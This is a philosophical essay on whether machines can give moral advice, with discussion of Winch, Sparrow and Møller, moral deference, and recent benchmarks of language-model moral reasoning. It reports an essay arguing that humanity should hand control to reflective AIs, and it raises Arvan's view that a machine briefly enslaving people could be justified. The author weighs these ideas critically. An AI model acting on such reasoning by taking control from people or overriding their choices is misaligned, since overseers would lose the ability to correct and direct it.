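Peter Winch defended a bolder version of the idea in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965). He argued against the principle that if something is right for one person to do, it is right for anyone in a relevantly similar situation. His main example came from Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. An officer on a British warship falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor, of plotting mutiny. Billy's stammer keeps him from answering, so he hits the officer, and the blow kills him. The penalty in wartime is death. Captain Vere believes that Billy is morally innocent, but has him hanged.

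Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and concluded that he could not have condemned Billy. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* notes that many moral realists would insist that at least one of them must be mistaken, probably because he has misperceived the situation. Winch disagreed. He thought that in making the decision, Vere found out what it was possible for him to do, and that another serious person might find out something different from the same facts. Levy, in *On Moral Understanding*, stresses that this doesn't let people make arbitrary exceptions for themselves. The situation still grounds each person's answer, but a person finds out through his decision how it engages his will.

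If Winch was right, a machine might have predicted what Vere would do, but it could not have discovered his limits for him. This resembles Chang's view that nobody else can make our commitments for us, except that Chang's chooser creates a new reason, while Winch's discovers a limit in himself.

One difficulty is that Winch never had to sentence anyone. Levy considers the objection that hypothetical decisions undermine Winch's account, and answers that decisions made in actual situations are different from hypothetical ones and more fundamental. This answer defends the theory, but it makes Winch's own verdict a guess about what he would decide.

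Defenders of the principle that like cases should be treated alike can also count Vere's character among the relevant circumstances. Anyone exactly like Vere should then do what Vere did, and Winch is no counterexample because he differs from Vere. *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021) concludes that the principle survives in a sense, but calls this neither an unqualified victory nor an inspiring result. A rule that applies only to people exactly like Vere gives the rest of us little guidance. It might be more useful to a machine, because a program with enough information about Vere could apply the rule to him.

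In *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), Alweiss denies that Winch's examples prove his point. She holds that we face moral dilemmas only when moral theory fails to provide an answer. If so, with a better theory, Vere might have known what to do, and someone else could have found that theory for him. She also thinks that Vere is caught between a moral duty and a political one. Reid's *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019) builds on Winch to respond to this reading.

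Sparrow does not go as far as Winch. He accepts that Adam's character and history may affect what dilemma Adam faces, but he denies that two people in Adam's position could decide differently and be equally right. His view therefore allows that there is a correct answer and that a machine could give it, but he denies that a machine could have the authority to advise Adam.

### The life behind the advice

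Sparrow accepts that people can properly ask for moral advice, and that asking sometimes shows they take a decision seriously. Some useful advice can come from anyone. For example, a student could explain to Adam how to calculate expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. But advice like this often leaves people unmoved. Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice.

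Suppose a woman who once told doctors to stop treating her own father says to Adam, "You'll live with it, whichever you choose." He has reason to listen to her, though the same sentence would be banal on a tea towel. Following Gaita, Sparrow says that some people "have something to say" on a subject while others who use the same words do not. We tell them apart by the lives they have led, and by their faces, voices and manner. Studying moral philosophy doesn't give anyone this authority, and there is little evidence that ethics teachers behave better than other people. An ethics course could be a short handout if moral truths worked like scientific ones.

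Gaita still held in 2025 that "nearly all moral thinking" is personal. He contrasted himself with philosophers who aspire to see the world as if from no place within it.

Sparrow argues that machines cannot have moral authority because they have neither the lives nor the faces it requires. He says we could not tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies to machines, and a machine can advise us only as a book can. He also concludes that training a machine on ethics textbooks or interviews with ethicists is hopeless, because there is no such thing as ethical expertise and so no collection of ethical truths for the machine to learn from.

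Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, a 2022 essay by the ethicist Nikolaj Møller, replies to Sparrow with another case. Ann and Greg, who are in their early thirties and live in London in 2027, dearly want a family but worry about what another child would do to the planet. They describe their situation and moral commitments to an app like Adam's and ask whether they should have a child, adopt one or stay childless. Contrary to their hopes, the app recommends that they stay childless.

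Møller thinks it could be reasonable for them to follow this advice. His first objection to Sparrow is that we don't need a face or a voice to recognise wisdom. Readers find it in books, and a paralysed army veteran who speaks through a machine can still give advice worth having. This is a good reply to Sparrow's point about bodies, but it doesn't answer his point about lives, because the veteran and the people who wrote the books have all had lives of their own.

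His next objection is that we can learn of someone's moral authority second-hand. A trusted friend may put my question to a friend of hers whom I have never met, and I may accept the answer on her word. But she must have had some way of recognising her friend's wisdom, so the example doesn't explain how we recognise moral authority in the first place.

In the third example, Henry is a shy man with a stutter who has spent years trying to live by Christian values. He judges Christian moral questions extremely well, though hardly anyone outside his family knows it. Møller says that Henry lacks moral authority but that people who know how well he judges have reason to follow his advice, so good judgement is what matters. Sparrow could answer that Henry does have authority with the people who know him, since a stutter doesn't prevent anyone from standing behind his words.

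Møller proposes that we should follow advice from anyone, human or machine, who is a better moral judge than we are. For example, if I suspect that a friend at work is being harassed, I might ask an outsider who is less biased and knows the signs. A better judge needs relevant moral experience and freedom from influences that distort judgement. A machine might one day have that freedom, but the experience is harder to get because, he says, it comes from acting and seeing what follows. An app that advises against having children has no experience of wanting them. This makes his test closer to Sparrow's than it first appears. He didn't think that any AI application in 2022 met both requirements, and he doubted that people would ever be comfortable consulting an app to make their most difficult choices.

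### Taking someone's word for it

Adam's use of his app is an example of moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons oneself. Most of us often defer to others about mortgages and engines. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses why deferring about morality might be worse. Possible explanations are that there is no moral knowledge, that nobody can pass it on just by telling others, or that deferring damages our characters. The explanation most associated with Hills is that we should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make our own judgements.

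As Semler noted, a person who understands why an act is wrong can apply the explanation to similar cases. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend told him so may not know whether eating oysters is wrong too. Adam is in the same position. If the doctors propose a risky operation next week, he will have to consult the app again. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this with Kant's view that we must do what duty requires because duty requires it. Hills suggests that grasping the reasons can help us meet this standard.

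Her critics agree that understanding is valuable. But *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) points out that relying on moral testimony may not be bad, even if it is often less than ideal, and that ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't by itself give us understanding. If Adam has thought for weeks and still can't see the answer, rejecting good advice may leave him with neither understanding nor knowledge. The three people waiting for organs may reasonably care more that he decides correctly than that he understands why.

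Defenders of deference also say that it can strengthen friendships and that it gives proper credit to people whom others have unfairly disbelieved. These are benefits of trusting people, so they don't support deferring to an app. The argument that deference reduces the risk of wrongdoing does support deferring to an app, provided that Adam has grounds to think the app reliable. Sparrow denies that anyone could calculate reliability in moral matters.

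A person can also weigh an adviser's verdict without simply obeying or ignoring it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems may be reliable enough to count as authorities, but that we should treat what they tell us as one reason among others, not as a replacement for our own reasons. Lange is discussing deference to AI in general, but for Adam this would mean that a surprising verdict from the app was grounds for thinking again. The finding stated in the title of *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) suggests that actual users may already behave somewhat like this.

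Advice can also be cooperative, when two people work through a question together. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that such advice, unlike simple deference, can be a source of moral understanding. That fits the version of Adam who questioned his app for a week. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) applies a similar standard to AI moral assistants. It warns that people who let AI make their moral decisions risk losing the ability to make them. It also argues that an assistant improves its users only by showing them correct and convincing moral reasoning.

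Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that moral understanding involves more than knowing why an act is right or wrong. Gaita's murderer, who knows the theory but has not taken in what he did to his victim, seems to lack this further understanding. If Adam could follow every step of the app's reasoning and still lack it, he would need something besides a better explanation.

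### Four things the app might lack

Four different complaints about Adam's app are easy to confuse. It might lack the right answer, the standing to advise him, the ability to help him understand, or responsibility for what happens.

Whether the AI has the right answer depends on Zack, Adam and the three strangers, and on what morality requires. Sparrow's three cases don't settle this. He could reply, with Gaita, that shallow thinking is a way of being wrong, so an answer Adam got without thinking can't be fully right. But judging Adam's thinking is different from judging Zack's treatment. If the doctors ought to have continued the treatment, Zack was wronged when they stopped, however deeply his son had thought about it.

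Standing concerns whether Adam has reason to listen. A stranger in the hospital corridor who tells him to let his father die may be correct and still have no business saying so. If the app lacks standing, Adam should give its bare verdict little weight, but he can assess an argument himself, as he did with the unsigned essay. Sparrow concedes that the value of theoretical advice doesn't depend on who gives it. He finds such advice is often "mere words", but that is a claim about what moves people, and good arguments sometimes do.

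The app can't pass on understanding if it gives Adam only a verdict. If it also gives an explanation, he may come to see something he had missed, even if the app has no understanding itself. People can likewise learn from a book, although its author usually does understand the subject. It is disputed whether AI systems have any understanding of their own. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes several recent accounts on which they could, including one by Simonelli that allows for conceptual understanding in a system that feels nothing.

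Of all the things Sparrow thinks machines lack, he is surest about responsibility. He struggles to imagine guilt ruining a machine's life or forgiveness transforming it, and he thinks no amount of output could remove our doubt about whether the machine really felt remorse. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects that people accept what AI systems tell them about facts but dismiss their reports about their inner states, which is exactly where believing them would create moral obligations. This is a fair criticism of our habits, but the paper also grants that every training method taints such testimony, so a language model's apology is weak evidence of remorse.

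But a human adviser couldn't take Adam's responsibility from him either. Pihlström (2011) observes in *Guilt* that guilt, in the morally deepest sense, seems to concern only the person who has it. The woman who advised Adam could share his grief and blame herself for bad advice, but the decision would still be his.

Someone could find the true answer to a moral problem, and the reasons for it, without having standing to advise Adam or being responsible for what he does. Sparrow gives good reasons why Adam can't get rid of his problem by consulting a machine, but they don't show that the machine couldn't solve it. His claim that machines have no ethical truths to learn from would show that the machine couldn't, if it were correct, but it rests on his claim that good moral advice gets its force from the adviser's life. That seems true of consolation and encouragement, but much less true of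 arguments.

### Decisions that no one person owns

Adam's problem is clearly his own. Ann and Greg share theirs, and they can't each act on a different answer. But many moral problems that humans have failed to solve belong to no one in particular. Nobody has to choose among Arrhenius's conditions on population ethics the way Adam has to choose for Zack, and if one of those conditions is false, it is false no matter who discovers this. The idea that moral problems are personal therefore has little bearing on whether a machine could make progress on such a question.

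Public decisions are harder to classify, because officials make them but other people bear most of the consequences. If Vere and Winch could both have been right, Billy Budd's life depended on which of them happened to be captain. Winch's view is plausible if we think about what a judge can live with, but a defendant has good reason to want the same sentence anyone else would get for the same act. This is a reason to make public decisions less personal, and some people have concluded that algorithms should guide or replace human judges.

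Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, gives reasons for keeping humans in charge that don't depend on Sparrow's view of advice. One reason starts, as Chang does, from choices in which no option is best. People who choose among several reasonable careers, for example, express and develop their characters, and they lose that chance if a machine chooses for them. Similar choices arise in court. He criticises a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein for treating bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, which leaves out how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's dependents. Some of the variation between judges may therefore be acceptable, though he admits that this is hard to balance against treating like cases alike.

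Tasioulas also thinks that humans should sometimes decide even when there is one correct answer. If a machine diagnoses cancer more accurately than a doctor, most patients will want the machine's diagnosis. Sentencing seems different. A robot judge might be less biased than a human one, but Tasioulas thinks we would lose the reciprocity between fellow citizens that the rule of law involves. He argues that defendants are entitled to reasons they can understand, from someone who shares in human solidarity and can be held to account. This is a persuasive argument for having a human pass sentence, but it doesn't imply that the human would reach a better sentence. A defendant facing ten extra years because of a judge's prejudice might gladly give up the reciprocity.

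Democracy raises the same issue on a larger scale. In a poll that Tasioulas cites, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. He replies that we value self-government not only for the quality of its decisions but also because taking part affirms that citizens are free and equal. Møller imagines a society that has given this up, where by 2050 the law forces everyone to wear a watch called a Philosopher King and obey its instructions about what they ought to do. Corruption falls and companies stop misleading customers about the environment, but people no longer make moral choices, and they are bitterly divided over whether the improvements were worth it.

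Others would accept something like this trade. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that humanity should hand over control to philosophically reflective AIs because they would probably be more virtuous than people, better at making decisions, and more likely to get important moral questions right. If that is true, keeping humans in charge could do great harm, because future generations would have to live with our mistakes. But the argument works only if we can recognise which AIs are virtuous and reflective before we give them control. It also doesn't answer Tasioulas, who thinks that how we reach a decision can matter even when the outcome is good.

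*Black Box Deployed* (2025) asks the more practical question of whether we can trust language models to speak and act in ethically acceptable ways, setting aside whether they genuinely understand morality. Such trust may be enough for a customer-service program. For weapons and courts, Sparrow would add that somebody remains responsible for whatever the system does, even in situations its designers and users did not foresee, and that this responsibility may be a strong reason not to use the system when the stakes are high enough.

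A parliament could also let machines do much of the moral inquiry and keep the vote for itself. Its members would then have to understand the machines' reasons well enough to reject them sometimes. If they voted as the machines recommended without judging the reasons, they would be doing what Adam did, with many more lives at stake.

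## Whether a machine can learn human moral concepts

A parliament that left moral inquiry to machines would rely on them to use words like "cruel" and "betrayal" much as its members do. According to step 4 of the sceptical argument, a machine without our moral concepts would not be answering our questions, however good its calculations were. Whether a machine would lack those concepts is partly a question about what it takes to learn a concept and partly one that researchers can test.

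Engineers could try to give a machine human moral concepts by writing rules for applying them or by showing it examples. The sceptic replies that rules are too rigid and that a machine can draw the wrong lesson from examples.

### Rules that run out

An engineer who wants a robot to obey Kant's ban on treating people merely as means has to tell it what the ban covers. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, considers a cautious reading on which the robot must never physically harm anyone who isn't already harming somebody else. Under this reading, the robot can't drag a man off a collapsing bridge if that would bruise him. The engineer can add exceptions for rescues and other cases, but people don't agree on the full list. Arvan doubts that anyone could turn kindness or friendship into rules with exceptions at all.

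The engineer could instead let the robot interpret the rule for itself. People already have this freedom, and some abuse it. A psychopath who watches an enemy drown can tell himself that he hasn't killed anyone and that the man had no right to his help. A machine might interpret a ban on harm as a reason to enslave people for their own protection, as a computer does in the film *I, Robot*. The engineer could rule out that interpretation in advance, but this might be a mistake. Arvan thinks that briefly enslaving people could be justified if nothing else would prevent a nuclear war that killed everyone.

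In his 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason", the philosopher John McDowell argued that however carefully someone wrote down what virtue requires, cases would turn up in which following the code mechanically would strike her as wrong. A kind person sees what a situation calls for rather than working it out from a definition of kindness, and no list of rules can fully replace this sensitivity.

The argument is weaker for rules that strangers must apply in the same way, such as a hospital's policy for allocating organs. We put up with some rigidity in public rules because we want to know in advance how officials will treat us. But Adam can't learn from any hospital policy whether stopping his father's treatment would be a betrayal.

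### Learning the wrong lesson

McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's story of a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. He insists that he is going on in the same way. All the examples he has seen fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4" just as well as they fit "add 2". Any finite set of examples will fit many rules that the teacher didn't intend.

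The same thing could happen with a moral word. Engineers might use the first four cases below to teach a machine what betrayal is, and then give it the last two.

| Case | Betrayal? | Did someone break a trust? | Did the other person find out and get upset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man reads his wife's diary and she catches him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A woman repeats a friend's secret and he hears about it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
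| A neighbour returns a ladder on time | No | No | No |
| A stranger wins at chess and the loser shrugs | No | No | No |
| *New:* an executor quietly ignores a dead woman's wishes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *New:* a teacher gives a fair mark and the student is furious | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns both match the correct answers in the first four cases. If the machine has learned the rule in the final column, it will get both new cases wrong. It will also tell Adam that nothing he does can betray Zack, because Zack is in a coma and will never find out. The engineers can eliminate this rule by adding the executor to the training examples, but other rules will still fit those examples.

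A child also hears of only a few betrayals, yet she soon understands that someone can betray the dead. The sceptic's explanation is that she shares her teachers' reactions, such as trusting people and minding when they talk about her behind her back. McDowell thought that our agreement in using such words rests on nothing deeper than a shared form of life. A machine does not share that form of life, so the sceptic expects it to misapply them sooner or later, as the pupil does.

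This last step is the weakest. The argument shows that a learner needs some tendency to generalise as we do, because examples alone don't determine how to apply a concept to new cases. It doesn't show that this tendency must come from having our feelings or living our kind of life. Training might produce it in some other way, and we can check by giving the machine cases unlike those in its training. A sceptic can rightly say that the machine might still diverge from us in the next case, however many tests it has passed, but Adam can't rule that out for his friends either.

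Arvan expects a machine that learned from human behaviour to repeat our moral failures, perhaps on a larger scale, but he doesn't think machines must fail. He thinks people settle how to interpret moral principles by imagining different pasts and futures and negotiating with one another. He argues that a machine with more processing power could do this more reliably, and would then make better moral choices than we do by our own standards. Someone can therefore accept that rules are too rigid and that learning from examples is risky, and still expect a machine to surpass us morally.

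### The nice teenager

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, think that even a machine that generalised correctly would lack practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. Aristotle distinguished this ability from good habits. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine trained on a large set of admirable decisions could act as a person with good habits would. They compare such a machine to a nice teenager, who means well but doesn't always know when to break a rule.

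In one example, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is away. You then get the chance to see a band you have wanted to hear all your life, but you would have to stay overnight and miss a day of watering. Many adults would forgive you for going, but a teenager bangs on the table and says that a promise is a promise.

Groff and Symons argue that a machine couldn't make this kind of judgement because it has no way to rank the principles it has learned. Suppose engineers train it on some examples that illustrate respect for individuals and others that illustrate fairness. When the two principles conflict over a scarce medicine, the machine needs a way to decide between them. More examples might show which principle wins in which cases, but then the machine would need a way to rank that training against the rest. The only rule that covers every situation is "do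 what the wise person would do", which doesn't help anyone who isn't already wise.

The regress depends on the machine learning each principle separately. An advice column usually contains several principles at once, along with what somebody decided and why. A machine that learned from advice columns would learn something about weighing principles as it learned the principles. It might still weigh them badly, but the regress doesn't show that it must.

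Groff and Symons also say that practical wisdom, by definition, isn't based on rules or generalisation. If so, a machine might match a wise person's decisions in every case checked and still not be wise in their sense. They would expect it to go wrong in a new situation, because circumstances keep changing and no training set covers them all. But a wise adult also has only past experience to go on in a new situation. Groff and Symons concede that their argument will not persuade Kantians or utilitarians, who don't recognise the need for this kind of wisdom.

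Groff and Symons's most relevant claim for unsolved moral problems is that machines conform, because a machine learning system is trained to produce outputs that are normal or probable given its training data. They say that it can't reflect critically on the principles behind its training. Such a machine could give advice on everyday matters like gardening, but it would not show us that everybody had been wrong about population ethics.

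### What people have already written

The arguments from rules and examples fit older designs better than current ones. Arvan discusses GenEth, a program that ethicists supplied with principles for particular situations, such as staying in lane and preventing imminent harm for a driving assistant. A learning algorithm then extended these principles to new cases, though it had very little to learn from.

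DeepMind later built a chatbot, also named Sparrow but unrelated to the philosopher, by training a language model to follow a set of rules, including one to avoid conspiracy theories. Groff and Symons explain that its designers taught it this rule with many examples rather than a definition. The chatbot then held back anything that looked too much like those examples. Groff and Symons regard the lack of a definition as a limitation, and they note that the chatbot couldn't settle conflicts between its rules. But most people can't define a conspiracy theory either, and on McDowell's view competent speakers don't need definitions of the moral words they use.

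A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before it gets any specifically moral training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that people have been discussing ethical dilemmas for centuries, leaving millions of books and articles for a model to learn from. Besides verdicts, these texts contain accusations of betrayal, excuses, and arguments about whether an act really was a betrayal. In novels about inheritance, for example, an executor can betray the dead, so a system that learned to continue such writing would be unlikely to settle on the rule that a betrayal has to upset its victim.

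Zhu and Lazar write that training on internet-scale text, and then on instructions and human feedback, was enough to produce at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning in machines. Until recently, many people expected that a machine with moral understanding would need either a hand-programmed moral theory or a way to work out values from people's choices.

A sceptic can reply that moral talk is only part of a form of life. People wrote about grief for readers who had lost someone or knew they would, and left out what those readers could supply themselves. A model can learn only what people wrote down. This worry is reasonable, and if it is right, models should do worse where moral judgement depends on things people rarely put into words. There is some evidence that they do. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Rezaei and colleagues in which models that process images did far worse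 than people at understanding social and physical norms in video filmed from a participant's point of view.

The reply from human writing also raises a problem for the optimist. The books from which a model learns what "betrayal" means contain both sides of the argument over Zack, so the model learns our disagreements along with our concepts, as we would expect from step 4.

### Whether people like the advice

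One way to test whether a machine uses moral concepts as we do is a moral Turing test, in which people try to tell the machine's moral judgements from a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had people compare explanations by GPT-4, a language model from 2023, with those by humans. Half of the acts being judged harmed a person directly, and the others only broke social conventions.

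The model failed the test because people could tell its explanations from those written by philosophy undergraduates. Yet they rated the model's explanations as better, by a wider margin for harmful acts than for breaches of convention. A machine can evidently fail this kind of test without reasoning worse than a person. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, and that people trained in ethics might have done better.

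Later researchers therefore compared models with a professional. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' dilemmas in a *New York Times* column called The Ethicist. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues reported that people rated GPT-4o's advice above that of a representative sample of Americans and above Appiah's. But Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns may have been in the model's training data.

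They avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style guide so that differences in writing would matter less. Their first study, from 2023, included 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 experts from academia and the clergy. None of them knew who had written what. Some rated single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, with no significant difference between GPT-4 and Appiah. Others chose between the two and preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 59.6 per cent among the online recruits, 55.5 per cent among the experts and 51.3 per cent among the business students. Only the online recruits' preference was clearly different from an even split, and only 11 experts made such choices.

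In a second study, with 642 people, 72.6 per cent preferred to get advice from a human when they had seen only the dilemmas. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's when labels showed who wrote it, and 46.3 per cent did without labels. Reading the advice therefore made much more difference than removing the labels.

This is good evidence that GPT-4, which other models have long since surpassed, could write ethical advice that people find useful. It is weaker evidence that the model had learned moral concepts. Readers may find advice useful because it is clear and calm, and not notice that it misses the point. The experts are a partial safeguard against this, but there were too few of them to settle much. The dilemmas were also of a kind that a columnist can deal with in a few paragraphs, so the results don't show that GPT-4 would have done as well with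 a problem that has defeated philosophers for decades.

### Whether models notice what matters

A better test of whether a machine has learned the wrong lesson is to change a case and see whether its answer changes when it should. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave 12 dilemmas to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet and compared their answers with those of 1,675 Iranian bilinguals in earlier studies. One dilemma, which resembled Adam's, was whether to use a comatose patient's organs to save five others. Both models sometimes chose the option with the best overall result and sometimes refused to break a moral rule to achieve it, depending on the scenario. This counts against step 4's picture of a machine that simply computes which action yields the most of some quantity. But this variation is desirable only if the models are responding to the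 morally relevant features of each scenario.

There is evidence that models often respond to the wrong parts of a case. In the 2025 study that supplied the five-part test of moral competence, Kilov and colleagues compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally beat the ordinary people on standard short cases, but several did worse than people when the researchers hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. Shaw and colleagues reported in 2026 that unrelated emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Zhu and Lazar discuss both results and also cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found that models' moral decisions show amplified cognitive biases.

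One of these is omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. A model with a strong omission bias might favour continuing Zack's treatment just because stopping it would be an act. But calling this a bias assumes that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, which many philosophers reject. The experiment can show that models favour inaction more than people do, but it can't show whether the models or the people are right.

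Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, report a more hopeful result with newer models. They tested whether models pick out the same moral features of a case after irrelevant noise is added. GPT-5.4 wrote the 1,000 cases, which covered concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from personal relationships to whole societies. The researchers then added three kinds of noise: short emotional stories, irrelevant details, and old chat conversations about something else. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and agreed almost completely that they were morally irrelevant.

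Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise. The researchers compared the lists using a program that turns text into a string of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, so that they didn't need a human or another chatbot as judge. They matched each feature in one list to the closest feature in the other and averaged the similarities, where 1 is the highest score.

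The eight models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Any two lists of moral considerations sound somewhat alike, so the researchers also compared lists for unrelated cases, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Under every kind of noise, every model's lists were clearly more alike than the lists for unrelated cases. A much smaller model from 2024 often scored at or below 0.61, the average for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

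The noise did change *how many* features the models listed in most conditions. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as the models dividing the same content more or less finely, but they admit that it might be a moral difference their measure is too coarse to detect. They also point out that a model that gave the same bland list for every case would get a perfect score, so stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient.

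The result is limited because language models supplied both the themes and the cases, and those same models were among the eight tested. Cases that a model writes may be unusually easy for models to read. The result also covers only the features that models identify, not the verdicts they reach, so it doesn't contradict Shaw and colleagues. A model might list the same considerations before and after reading a sad story but weigh them differently.

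Still, the result counts against the expectation that models would latch on to accidental features of their training examples. These models found roughly the same moral content in a thousand cases even with distractions added. If they had learned something like the rule about getting upset, an irrelevant emotional story would probably have exposed it.

### Listing reasons and weighing them

Groff and Symons would not be surprised that a machine can list moral considerations, since a nice teenager can too, but they doubt that it can weigh them. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed test of weighing, because it grades a model's reasoning and not its conclusion.

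Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. Some scenarios are domestic, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend has made. In others, an AI has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The 23,018 criteria are weighted from plus 3 for something critically important to minus 3 for a critical fault. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria. A language model judges which criteria a piece of reasoning meets.

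To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases. The two groups of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So a model could score well even if it disagreed with an expert about what to do.

The models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither a model's size nor its success on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted its success at moral reasoning. According to the blog post *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, the models averaged 77.5 per cent on criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5 per cent on criteria about bringing together competing considerations and justifying the trade-offs, a pattern Groff and Symons would predict.

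Zhu and Lazar think these results understate what the models can do. A person answering a dilemma doesn't mention every relevant consideration, and leaving one out doesn't show that she was unaware of it. Their own encouraging figures come from giving models the experts' task of writing the criteria. For each model, the table compares the share of the experts' criteria it covered this way with the score of its ordinary answers on the same 100 cases.

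| Model | Writing criteria (%) | Ordinary answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |

The last two models are tiny by current standards, yet one of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing criteria. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. I think it also shows that the task is too easy to measure competence. If almost any language model can list most of what a philosopher would mention, the list is evidence that the model has absorbed how people talk about such cases, but little evidence of how well it would decide one. The right-hand column separates strong models from weak ones much better, and Zhu and Lazar agree that it reflects a different ability, that of organising the considerations into a sound answer.

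They also object to the scores in that column because they found that 44 per cent of the experts' sets of criteria broke the benchmark's own requirement of generality. Rewriting those criteria to meet it raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. This suggests that a good part of the models' apparent weakness came from how the experts worded the criteria. The higher scores don't show that the models weigh considerations well, because a model can satisfy a criterion about trade-offs by discussing them sensibly without letting them affect its recommendation. The automated judge that Chiu and colleagues chose also makes mistakes, scoring about 76 out of 100 for accuracy against human graders in its worst category.

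So the evidence about noticing what matters is fairly strong, and the evidence about weighing it is still in dispute.

### Right answers and competence

All these tests face what Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call the facsimile problem. A model might imitate moral reasoning without having the ability that produces it in people. When a person answers a hard moral question well, we usually infer that she understood it. That inference is less safe for a language model, because its training data may include the same question, several answers and a discussion of which was best.

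Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Another, the philosopher Joshua May, explained their proposals to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. They want tests that can't have appeared in a model's training data and that make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. Models have little existing writing to draw on for one of their examples, which involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

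They also want researchers to vary each case systematically. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when it learns about the party, but not when it learns that the lie was on a Tuesday. The format of the question shouldn't matter either. In one study they cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list.

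Changing the details of a case is a better way to check whether a model has learned the wrong lesson than asking whether people like its advice. The test in the 2026 paper by Kilov and colleagues changes only details that shouldn't matter. A full test would also change details that do matter. In the betrayal example, a tester could say that the diary's owner is dead, or that she gave permission, and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

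People wouldn't always pass such tests either. The wording of a question affects human judgements too, and we don't usually conclude that people lack moral concepts. So a failure or two wouldn't show that a model lacks them. The sceptic would have much better evidence if a model made mistakes no person would make, and kept making them after someone pointed them out.

A remaining difficulty is that reasonable people disagree. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one of its own. It might argue in line with Zack's published work on one occasion and with his private life on another. This could mean that the model understands both views, as a good teacher would, or that it has no view. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports a 2024 study that suggests the second, in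 which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed almost no connection between the values they professed and their judgements about particular cases. Both models are old, so the finding may not hold for current ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing for this kind of coherence before asking whether a model's values are right.

May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he says future ones might. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, concludes that the best models probably reason about morality better than the median human, and invites readers to try them. The two sides disagree partly because they are making different claims. May's claim is that nobody has yet shown that the models respond to the right reasons, which could be true even if they give better answers than most of us would.

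A model that passed every test in the roadmap would show only that it can use our concepts as well as a competent person can. That would refute the claim that a machine must lack those concepts, but it wouldn't show that the machine could solve a problem that competent people have not solved. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers and found that most tests check whether models match human judgements on carefully prepared cases. If a machine discovered that nearly everyone was wrong about what we owe to future generations, it would score lower on such a test for saying so.

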